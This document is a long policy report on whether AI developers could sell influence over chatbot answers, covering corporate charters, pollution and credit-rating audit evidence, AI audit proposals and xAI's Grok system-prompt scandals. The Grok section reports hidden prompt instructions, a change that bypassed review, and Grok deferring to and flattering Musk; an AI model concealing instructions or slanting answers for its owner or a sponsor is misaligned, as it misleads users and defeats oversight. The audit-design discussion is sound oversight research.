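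In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the lawyers who designed the trust wrote that a large enough majority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. Fortune (2026) calls this power a kill switch. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the blogger loops found no such override in the charter in force shortly before the offering, and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. He expects the founders largely to run Anthropic until enough of them leave, and the trust to run it after that.

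Changing the charter normally requires approval from the board, most of which the trust elects, and from the stockholders, among whom the founders have a majority. This makes the purpose clause hard to rewrite, but Anthropic could sell influence over Claude's answers, or drop its ad-free pledge, without changing the charter. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees could replace the directors who allowed a paid deal, but they would first have to learn about it. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but an advertising contract is a much smaller step.

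### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later added a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025 it turned that subsidiary into a PBC, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so it has more formal power over OpenAI's board than the trust has over Anthropic's. But the two OpenAI boards began with almost the same members, who are unlikely to remove themselves as company directors over decisions they supported.

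The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states, and they had a say in the change because it involved charitable assets. They agreed not to oppose it after OpenAI made several commitments. The company's mission would stay the same as the foundation's. The foundation's safety committee would be able to halt the release of a model. OpenAI would give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance. On safety and security, directors would consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

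The last undertaking replaces the balancing duty with a stricter rule for one subject, which shows that a PBC can bind itself more tightly than the statute requires. The stricter rule probably does not cover advertising, because few people would call advertising a matter of safety or security. OpenAI announced its ads less than three months after the recapitalisation and presented them as a way to widen access to ChatGPT. On that reasoning, ads advance its mission to benefit all of humanity.

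An attorney general can also enforce OpenAI's undertakings without owning shares, by demanding documents and going to court. Neither ChatGPT's users nor Anthropic's can do this under a charter. But OpenAI and the attorneys general can renegotiate the undertakings. One critic told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure hinder a stock market listing at a reasonable price.

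### xAI gives up the form

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the PBC. Its purpose was to have a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole. In August 2025 CNBC reported, based on state records, that xAI had ended this status by May 2024 without announcing it. Before the change became public, Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission.

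A public benefit charter therefore lasts only as long as the company's owners want it to. xAI's owners did not need the consent of Grok's users or of any independent trustee to give up the status. Keeping it might not have changed Grok's answers anyway, because a board could have defended Musk's plan to sell places in Grok's suggestions by arguing that the revenue would help pay for AI that benefits society.

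### Ben & Jerry's against its owners

The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had stronger protection than a general balancing duty. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the sale agreement created an independent board responsible for the brand's social mission. The board could choose its own successors, while Unilever controlled finance and operations. Unlike Claude's users, the board also had an agreement it could sue to enforce.

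The arrangement led to conflict when pursuing the mission became expensive. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever faced a backlash from investors and several American states, and in 2022 it sold the brand's Israeli business to a local licensee who continued sales in the West Bank. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued Unilever, and they settled that December. In 2024 Ben & Jerry's sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking its public statements on Gaza and other subjects.

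Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which gave Ben & Jerry's board an owner that had not negotiated the original agreement. Magnum introduced term limits that removed the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, and other long-serving directors. It has since accused her of fostering a toxic culture, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026), though the two were by then in a bitter dispute. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charitable arm, said in July 2026 that funding cuts had put its operations at risk. Magnum replied that it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation, according to Harvey's *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored* (2026).

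On 21 August 2026, a federal judge dismissed major portions of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit against Unilever (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Claims about payments and governance survived (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*). By then, the people behind the suit were former directors (Mishra, 2026, *Magnum welcomes pruning of Ben & Jerry's lawsuit*). Co-founder Ben Cohen said the dispute was about whether the company would go on taking stands "that not everybody agrees with" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch*).

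The case is not over, and a political campaign differs from a refusal to sell recommendations. Still, the 2000 agreement did not stop the owner from undoing the board's best-known decision or changing who could serve on the board. A body that guards a model's answers would need members and money that the developer cannot take away. The claims about payments and governance survived, perhaps because a court can more easily decide whether a company owed a sum than whether it respected a social mission.

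### Why a broad purpose forbids no payment

Suppose a mattress company offers a developer $50 million a year to make its model recommend the company's mattresses more often. The developer is a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to benefit humanity. Its directors commission a report, which finds that the mattresses are good and that the money would pay for safety research and a million free accounts. None of the directors has a stake in the mattress company, and they approve the deal.

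A stockholder who sued would have to show that no person of sound judgment could have approved the deal. She could argue, perhaps correctly, that biased advice harms users and damages trust in AI. But the directors have considered users' interests, and the statute lets them decide that other benefits weigh more. A broader charter purpose lets them cite more good uses of the money. If the developer had publicly promised independent answers, the deal might deceive consumers under the FTC's rules, but that liability would come from the promise, not the charter.

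Directors who wanted to refuse the $50 million could cite the same purpose. Because it supports either decision, outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about which one the board will make. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". When the purpose is broad, the directors decide both what counts as public benefit and whether the company has provided it.

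### A narrower clause

A charter can contain more than a statement of purpose. A developer that wanted to bind itself could add a clause along these lines:

1. The company will not accept money, discounts or anything else of value from a third party in return for changing what its models say in their answers.
2. The company may show labelled ads that have no effect on the answers. It may also let a business instruct a model inside that business's own product, if users can see whose product it is.
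3. The company may change this clause only with the written consent of the trust and after 90 days' public notice.
4. A named watchdog may inspect any contract that concerns the models' answers, and may ask a Delaware court to stop a breach.

The table compares the clause with a broad purpose in several deals that a developer might consider.

| Deal | Under a broad purpose | Under the clause |
|---|---|---|
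| A mattress maker buys a labelled ad below the answer | Allowed | Allowed |
| A mattress maker pays for mentions in the answer | Allowed if directors find enough benefit | Forbidden |
| A trade association pays a yearly fee for answers that dwell on foam | Allowed if directors find enough benefit | Forbidden |
| A computing supplier gives a discount in return for favourable answers | Allowed if directors find enough benefit | Forbidden |
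| A retailer tells the model in its own shopping assistant to favour its own goods | Allowed | Allowed |
| Staff keep whichever product changes raise merchants' revenue | Allowed | Probably allowed, because nobody agreed to sell a change |

An ad-free company such as Anthropic could delete the permission for labelled ads. OpenAI could name its foundation as guardian instead of the trust, though the foundation would be better in that role if fewer of its directors also sat on the company's board.

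Under the clause, a judge would have to decide only whether the company took something of value in return for changing answers, not review how directors weighed humanity's interests against profit. The statute's minimum shareholding applies only to suits over the balancing duty, so it would not block a suit over the clause. If the clause is written as a limit on the company's powers, Delaware law already lets any stockholder ask a court to stop the company from exceeding them.

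Even if the charter gives the watchdog a right to sue, a judge might turn it away as an outsider, because a charter mainly governs relations among a company, its directors and its stockholders. To address this, the company could issue the watchdog a single share with no financial value that carries the rights of inspection and suit, just as Anthropic's Class T shares carry the right to elect directors. A separate contract between the company and the watchdog would provide a second basis for suing.

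The watchdog could be a consumer organisation that tests products, or a new body with its own trustees. To avoid the troubles of Ben & Jerry's board and foundation, it should choose its own members, and the developer should fund it with an endowment at the start. The clause also has to bind any company that buys the developer. If Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust, they could disable it first and then amend the clause. The charter should therefore pass the power of consent to the watchdog if the trust ever loses its independence.

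### Objections from rigidity, definition and investors

Directors may reasonably fear that a clause written in 2026 will fit badly in 2031. By then AI agents may do much of people's shopping, and merchants' fees may be the usual way to fund free access. The trust could consent to an amendment, so the clause would delay a change of business model by some months instead of ruling it out. Stubborn or slow trustees could block the change or delay it further. But if the directors could waive the clause whenever it became inconvenient, it would give users little more assurance than a promise on a web page.

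Defining what counts as selling influence is harder. A contract between large companies for billions of dollars' worth of computing may also include joint marketing, early access to models and a vague promise of "prominence". The words "in return for" cover an explicit sale but not an unwritten understanding. A wider ban on any payment that might affect answers would cover payments from almost every business customer, since developers adapt their models to what large customers want.

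Commissions are a borderline case, because even a uniform rate rewards the developer for naming expensive hotels. The clause could allow them only if every merchant pays the same rate and the developer hides the fees from the ranking system and its staff. For other doubtful deals, the developer could ask the watchdog for a ruling in advance, and the watchdog could publish its reasons without naming the parties. Some cases would remain unclear, but the clause would clearly prohibit the $50 million mattress deal, which the balancing duty permits.

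Investors may object that the clause gives up revenue and invites lawsuits. The lost revenue is probably small for a company that doesn't intend to sell influence. As an invented example, if investors saw a 5% chance that Anthropic would otherwise earn $10 billion from such sales over its lifetime, the clause would cost them $500 million on average, or about 0.04% of a company worth roughly $1.4 trillion at the offering price. These investors paid a record sum for shares with almost no say in the business, so they evidently accept unusual restrictions when they like the company's prospects.

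The risk of lawsuits deserves more weight. A rival could buy one share and sue in the hope of seeing confidential contracts. The charter could reduce this risk by letting only the watchdog inspect the contracts and requiring it to keep them secret unless it finds a breach. Even so, a developer with no plan to sell influence might refuse the clause on its lawyers' advice, so a refusal is weak evidence of bad intentions. Adopting the clause would be better evidence of good intentions, because a developer that meant to sell influence would be giving the watchdog the right to read the contracts.

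## Third-party audits: the Gujarat experiment, credit ratings and AI

An auditor who can read a developer's contracts protects users only by reporting what they find. Most auditors work for the company they inspect, which can hire someone else the next year if it dislikes the report. The best evidence on how much this arrangement matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed auditors' working terms and sent engineers to repeat the auditors' measurements.

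### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported.

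Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe an experiment that they ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. At about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers changed the audits in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
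2. They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, so no money came from the plant.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

To score accuracy, the researchers calculated this for each pollutant:

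d = (auditor's reading − engineers' reading) / s

Here s is the standard deviation of the engineers' readings, a measure of how much they vary. An auditor's score was the average of d across water and air pollutants. Zero meant a perfect match, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

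Late in the second year, engineers also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. At those plants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The table shows the results for soot and dust. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| Share of plants just below the limit for soot and dust | Old system | New system |
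|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the engineers | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded this limit, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had evidently made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

Across all pollutants, the new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to around 5% of readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more pollution at the plants audited under the new terms, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

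The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This was because accurate reports changed what a plant did only if the regulator was likely to punish it. Plants that exceeded a limit more than tenfold faced a closure warning or a power cut in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% above it.

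The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them, but it does offer some clues. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, although the researchers had not randomised the timing. Under the old system, audit firms also became more accurate after engineers rechecked one of their client plants. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. A well-paid auditor whom nobody checks can take the money without reporting accurately, and an auditor chosen by the plant still profits from a reputation for leniency.

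In 2015 Gujarat's regulator introduced software that assigns auditors to plants at random across the state, and the plants pay a fixed fee. National rules introduced in August 2025 also require random assignment, according to TaxTMI, an Indian tax and legal information service. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in authority and transparency could still undermine the auditors' credibility. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

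### Credit ratings, where the client pays

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors rely on it, but usually the borrower chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival S&P kept charging investors until July 1974.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the gap between those dates to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

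A higher rating can still be informative. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults once issuers paid them. One possible reason is that a borrower tells more to an agency it has hired. An AI developer might likewise open more files to an auditor it chose than to one imposed on it, so an imposed auditor could learn less unless the audit terms guarantee access.

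Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, measured the conflict of interest more directly. They studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. On one such loan to Disney, for $2.25 billion, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have added up to $225,000 a year in interest. An agency that ignored its clients' costs would be equally willing to make either downgrade if the company's finances justified it. The study found that when a downgrade was one standard deviation costlier, agencies were 26% less likely to make it in a given quarter. The effect was stronger for clients who were potentially more profitable to the agency. It also held when the researchers compared the same loan at different times, so it can't be explained simply by healthier companies choosing such loans.

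The agencies' ratings of mortgage securities contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion over those ratings, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay $864 million. Both renewed their commitment to impartial ratings. Yet Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that agencies had become more willing to make costly downgrades, either after the crisis or after S&P's settlement. Their data end in December 2016, less than two years after that settlement and before Moody's, so the agencies could have changed later.

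American reformers considered taking the choice of agency away from borrowers. Under the Franken Amendment, part of the 2010 financial reform law, an outside body would assign agencies to rate complex securities unless the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found a better system. Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)* sets out the terms. In December 2012 the SEC described three options and recommended a roundtable on them, according to the law firm Orrick. The SEC did gain more power to supervise the agencies, and its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists years of examination reports, but borrowers still pay for their own ratings.

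The problem may have moved to newer markets. American insurance supervisors compared agencies' confidential ratings with their own and found that those from smaller agencies were notably higher on average, according to press reports reprinted in a document from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Kroll, one of the smaller agencies, called the research "statistically unsound".

Charging investors for ratings instead also risks bias. Investors who already hold a bond want it rated highly, and *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports preliminary evidence that their preferences can bias the ratings they pay for. An audit of ChatGPT paid for by OpenAI's competitors would deserve similar suspicion.

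People who read an audit also need to know who paid for it. In Herpfer and Maturana's study, the margin that banks charged over a benchmark interest rate was about 6% larger when the rating agencies' conflict of interest was one standard deviation larger. Investors who later bought the loans from the banks seem to have largely ignored the conflict, although the evidence on them covers only 75 loans. Chatbot users are more like these investors, because most would see an "independently audited" badge and never ask who had chosen the auditor.

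### Following the money and the answer

An audit of a promise not to sell influence would need two kinds of inspector. The first would carry out a payment audit, a search for any payment tied to the content of answers. This inspector would examine:

- contracts with advertisers, merchants and large business customers, along with the emails in which staff negotiated them
- each customer's payments, refunds and credits, compared with those of similar customers
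- barter, such as free data or publicity
- agreements with investors and cloud computing suppliers
- the bonuses and targets of everyone who can change an answer

The second inspector would carry out a technical audit of current and past system prompts, the code that ranks search results, the fine-tuning data, the instructions to people who grade the model's answers, and the software that picks tokens. The inspector would also need the change logs for each.

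Suppose a developer buys computing with a list price of $10 billion a year. Customers of that size usually get 20% off, but this developer gets 21%, which saves it another $100 million. In return, it agrees to have its model recommend the supplier's web hosting more often. The payment auditor finds a slightly generous discount, which a good negotiator might have won. The technical auditor finds that the ranking code adds a few points to the supplier's score under the label "reliability", which might reflect an honest engineering judgement. Either auditor alone could reasonably investigate no further. Together they would see that the extra points appeared nine days after the discount, and would ask the engineer to say who requested them.

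The table shows what each audit would probably catch by itself in this and other cases.

| Arrangement | Payment audit alone | Technical audit alone |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier gives a discount in return for favourable answers | Finds the discount, but perhaps not the reason for it | Finds the higher score, but not the discount |
| A trade association pays a yearly fee for answers that dwell on foam mattresses | Finds the contract | May find only training examples about foam |
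| A mattress maker bribes an engineer | Misses it, because the company receives nothing | Can find an unexplained change in the log |
| Bids alter the choice of tokens, as in AdSteer | Finds charges for individual words | Finds the code |
| Staff earn bonuses on merchants' revenue | Finds the bonus scheme | Sees many ordinary product changes |
| A salesperson makes an unwritten promise that nobody carries out | Probably misses it | Has nothing to find |

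The inspectors should share their findings as they work. The payment auditor can supply a list of companies that give the developer anything of value, including those that don't advertise. The technical auditor can then compare the model's answers with and without a suspicious prompt or ranking score, which black-box tests can only approximate. A bias in the weights is harder to remove, but if the developer has kept older versions of the model, the auditor can compare answers from before and after the suspect training.

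Reading a random sample of contracts would often miss a secret deal. If k contracts contain an improper promise and the auditor reads a share f of all contracts, the chance of reading at least one of the k is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

A random 10% sample of contracts has a 65% chance of including at least one that sells influence if there are ten, but only a 10% chance if there is one. Anthropic has 11,900 large customers, so the auditor should start with companies whose products Claude often recommends, and use software to search the other contracts for words such as "ranking" and "prominence". The developer's large contracts could also let the auditor inspect the other party's records of the deal. Those records, such as a mattress maker's marketing documents, might describe the deal more plainly than the contract does.

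Financial auditors already read many of these contracts, but they do so to decide whether the accounts are fairly stated. If a customer paid $50 million for software and favourable answers together, and the developer recorded it all as software revenue, total revenue would still be right. The sum might also be too small to matter to the auditors. A common rule of thumb treats errors below about 0.5% of revenue as unimportant, and 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 would be roughly $80 million.

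A payment audit also has no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements. An engineer can return to a chimney and sample the smoke again, but a second auditor who reads the same contracts will also miss whatever the developer withheld. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A supervising body could arrange with a few of the developer's lawyers to place a fictitious contract in the files, or a line from a fictitious sponsor in an archived prompt. An auditor who missed it would lose part of the fee. This would test the auditor's diligence, but not whether the developer had handed over everything.

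Audits can also protect an honest developer. An auditor who has read the contracts and traced the training data can make a scandal based on false claims less likely, which gives developers more reason to be honest.

### Who inspects AI developers now

Outside inspection of leading AI models has focused mainly on safety. The research organisations METR and Apollo Research have tested models for dangerous abilities and deception, and Britain's government-funded AI Security Institute has tested some before release. METR has relied mainly on donations rather than fees from developers, but developers have given it free access to their models, which is valuable and which they can withdraw.

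*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Developers that share more usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can also influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. A plant in Gujarat had much the same advantages under the old system.

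The paper comes from a group led by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summarizes his view that AI companies shouldn't grade their own homework. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls the institute a think tank that is trying to work out how to make outside audits effective and universal. It has raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. Employees may know best what needs inspecting, but they may also own shares in those companies, so an institute that sets standards for auditors should disclose such gifts.

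Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and they recommend it as a minimum for all frontier developers, meaning those whose models are at most about a year behind the best. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the organisation as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at level 4.

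This is a serious limitation when auditing for paid steering, because a developer that secretly sold influence would probably try to deceive its auditor too. A level 2 audit could still find a careless deal, a badly designed bonus scheme or a salesperson acting alone, but it could not assure users that a determined chief executive had hidden nothing.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: misuse by outsiders, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. None of these is explicitly about payment for answers. Paid steering is a poor fit for unintended behaviour, because a model that recommends a sponsor is doing what its developer intended. The proposed access would still suit a technical audit well, since it includes model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews. A payment audit would also need access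 to commercial contracts and billing records.

It is unclear whether any auditor has examined a frontier developer for commercial influence, since one could have done so under a confidential contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published promises don't provide for such an audit. The outside work on ChatGPT's ads that Friedler and colleagues described measured the ads, not payments or the code behind the answers. The audits that ChatGPT faces under the EU's Digital Services Act might come closer, but how much of the chatbot they will cover is not yet settled.

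The timing of an audit matters as much as the auditor's access, because a developer can replace a system prompt within the hour and a yearly inspection may soon be out of date. If a developer steers answers for two months of the year, one surprise check of the live prompt has a 17% chance of catching it, while twelve checks at random times have an 89% chance. Brundage and colleagues want software to monitor the parts that change quickly, and want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For example, an auditor's approval could expire whenever the developer rewrites its ranking code or signs a large contract with a company whose products the model recommends.

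They also suggest that some auditors read the most sensitive material on the developer's premises. An evaluator based there full-time could also attend the meetings where staff decide which product changes to keep, and might notice a gradual shift in merchants' favour that no contract mentions. Bank supervisors already place examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons. But someone who works alongside the product team every day, and may hope to join it, could come to see its decisions as reasonable. The evaluator should therefore report to an outside employer and move to another developer after a year or two.

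### Confidentiality, cost and capture

Developers will object that an auditor could leak their prices, ranking methods or training data. The risk is real, particularly if the auditor also works for competitors, but companies already accept it with accountants, possible buyers and the security testers they pay to break into their systems. An AI developer could reduce the risk by keeping the documents on its own premises, letting only two or three named auditors see the most sensitive ones, and running some tests inside secure hardware that releases only the result.

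The public report can leave out customers' names and prices. Along with the auditors' conclusion, it should state how many contracts they read, how they chose them, which systems they examined, what the developer refused to show them and how many breaches they found. The auditor needs the right to publish an unfavourable conclusion without the developer's approval. The developer could have two weeks to correct factual errors in the report, but not to negotiate its conclusion.

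Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. As a rough guess, a team of 20 specialists at $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, or 1% of the $1 billion annual rate that OpenAI's advertising business had reached by August 2026. A small developer could not afford that, but it might need only a short check of its largest contracts and its prompts, since it has fewer of both. The developer's engineers would also have to explain undocumented code to the auditors, and their time may cost more than the audit team.

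Very cheap audits should arouse suspicion. In Gujarat, plants paid auditors less than the measurements cost, and that alone suggested the auditors were not doing the work. Auditors of AI developers should publish their fees and hours so that outsiders can judge whether they could have read what they say they read.

Auditor capture is the hardest problem, and the Gujarat experiment offers a partial remedy. Developers could pay into a common fund according to their revenue. An independent body would manage the fund, assign auditors, set their fees and send a second team to repeat part of their work. Brundage and colleagues propose other safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, a waiting period before people move between developers and audit firms, and a body to oversee the auditors. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies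 they inspect.

The remedy is harder to apply to AI because Gujarat has hundreds of textile plants, while there are only a handful of leading AI developers and few people with the skills to audit them. If three audit firms served five developers, each firm would expect to audit the same client again soon, and its staff would know that the developers offered the best-paid jobs. Longer assignments would help by giving auditors the months they need to learn a developer's systems, and a fixed end date would reduce what they gain from pleasing the developer. The fund could also train new auditors and hire people from outside the industry, such as forensic accountants, who can read a contract without knowing how to train a model.

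The law also required the Gujarat plants to submit an audit, and the regulator could close a plant that failed to do so. A developer that volunteers for audits can withdraw after the first embarrassing report. To make its commitment credible, it could pay for five years of audits in advance, give up any right to a refund, and agree that the auditor will announce a withdrawal on the day it happens.

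## Published system prompts: xAI's Grok

A developer can post its system prompt online at almost no cost, which lets everyone read a private file that an audit would show to only a few people. Elon Musk's xAI began doing this in May 2025 for its chatbot Grok, which also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X. Two scandals over Grok's instructions led to the decision, and more followed. As far as anyone knows, the scandals involved the influence of xAI's owner and staff rather than payments, but a sponsor's instruction could reach the model through the same prompt.

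### February 2025: a list of sources to ignore

On 23 February 2025 an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of Grok's prompt. VentureBeat reported that the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Walls's post, which Latin Times reproduces, the line was in the part of the prompt that deals with search results.

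xAI had not yet published its prompts, but it didn't stop Grok from repeating them to people who asked. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that a former OpenAI employee had added the line without asking anyone, according to Fortune (2025). xAI removed it after users complained. Babuschkin also said that the company left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

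Because the system prompt was public, anyone could read the rule in plain English. They would have had trouble noticing the missing sources from Grok's answers alone. It is unclear how long the line had been in use before Walls found it.

### May 2025: "white genocide"

In the early hours of 14 May, someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI called the change unauthorised two days later, as it had called an earlier change in February. In its statement, quoted by IT-Online, xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not disclose the wording or who had written it.

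xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share files and record each change to them. It also promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. The person responsible had bypassed the existing review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

The replies were so out of place that users noticed something was wrong without seeing the prompt. A public prompt could have shown them the cause, but only if xAI's software had published every change automatically, because someone who evades an internal review is unlikely to post the change on GitHub by hand.

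### July 2025: the missing text

By early July xAI had added a line telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, followed by "No need to repeat this to the user." Users accused the company of pushing Grok to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). Because xAI had published the prompt, outsiders could see both the slant and the instruction not to mention it.

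That same week Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". The programmer Simon Willison read the published prompt and guessed that two lines had caused this, the one about media bias and another telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI then blamed different text, which described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text appeared nowhere in the published history. xAI was updating its public repository of prompts by hand, and he urged the company to automate the updates.

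Because the record was incomplete, a careful reader had settled on what xAI says was the wrong cause. The prompt may not have been the whole cause either. Another programmer, Ian Bicking, argued that a small prompt change could not make other companies' models behave this way.

### July 2025: looking up Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week. When users asked the new model whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before answering. Gizmodo credits the data scientist Jeremy Howard with the discovery, although he was following up earlier posts by X users. In Howard's video, Grok consulted 29 of Musk's posts and answered "Israel".

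In *Grok*, Willison (2025) reports reproducing the search for Musk's views on his first attempt. He then asked Grok for its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. When he replaced "who do you support" with "who should one support", Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides instead. He guessed that Grok looked up Musk's views when asked for its own because it could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner.

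xAI confirmed most of this on 15 July. It said that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, and therefore looked for what xAI or Musk might have said. The company added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and published the change on GitHub. Publication let outsiders inspect the repair, but it could not have revealed the original problem, because no line in the prompt had caused it.

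Four months later, the version of Grok on X began to praise Musk absurdly, ranking him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Grok's private chatbot rated James's physique higher. The Verge's *Grok’s Elon Musk worship is getting weird* reported that the prompts on GitHub, which xAI had updated three days earlier, still included an instruction not to base answers on Musk's beliefs and contained nothing that clearly explained the praise. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to provoke such replies, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

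### A repository out of date

xAI has since let its repository go stale. In late October 2025 the latest change was already about seven weeks old. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page still gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the chatbot's prompts, although the company had changed other repositories that same month. By then it had released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, according to xAI's list of announcements. It could have run both on the old prompts, but that is unlikely.

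The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says that xAI "regularly releases" Grok's prompts and dates the last update to December 2025. The dates on GitHub don't show regular releases. Willison was closer to the truth in April 2026 when he called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products.

The repository never included all of Grok's prompts. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that Grok's website revealed the instructions for characters such as a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The Future of Life Institute's lists of the repository's contents do not include these instructions.

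xAI did publish the prompts of one newer product. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, its coding tool, could upload entire folders of their files to xAI's storage. The company disabled the feature and released the tool's code, including its prompts. It put everything online in a single batch, so readers cannot see what earlier versions said. As in May 2025, xAI published after a scandal, when it needed to regain trust.

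### From an owner's instruction to a sponsor's

A mattress maker could buy a system prompt line much like the one Walls found in February. An instruction to ignore reviews saying that the company's mattresses sag would make the model more likely to recommend them, without adding promotional words to the answer. In flight-booking experiments by Wu, Liu and colleagues, a single sentence naming the sponsors often changed what models recommended.

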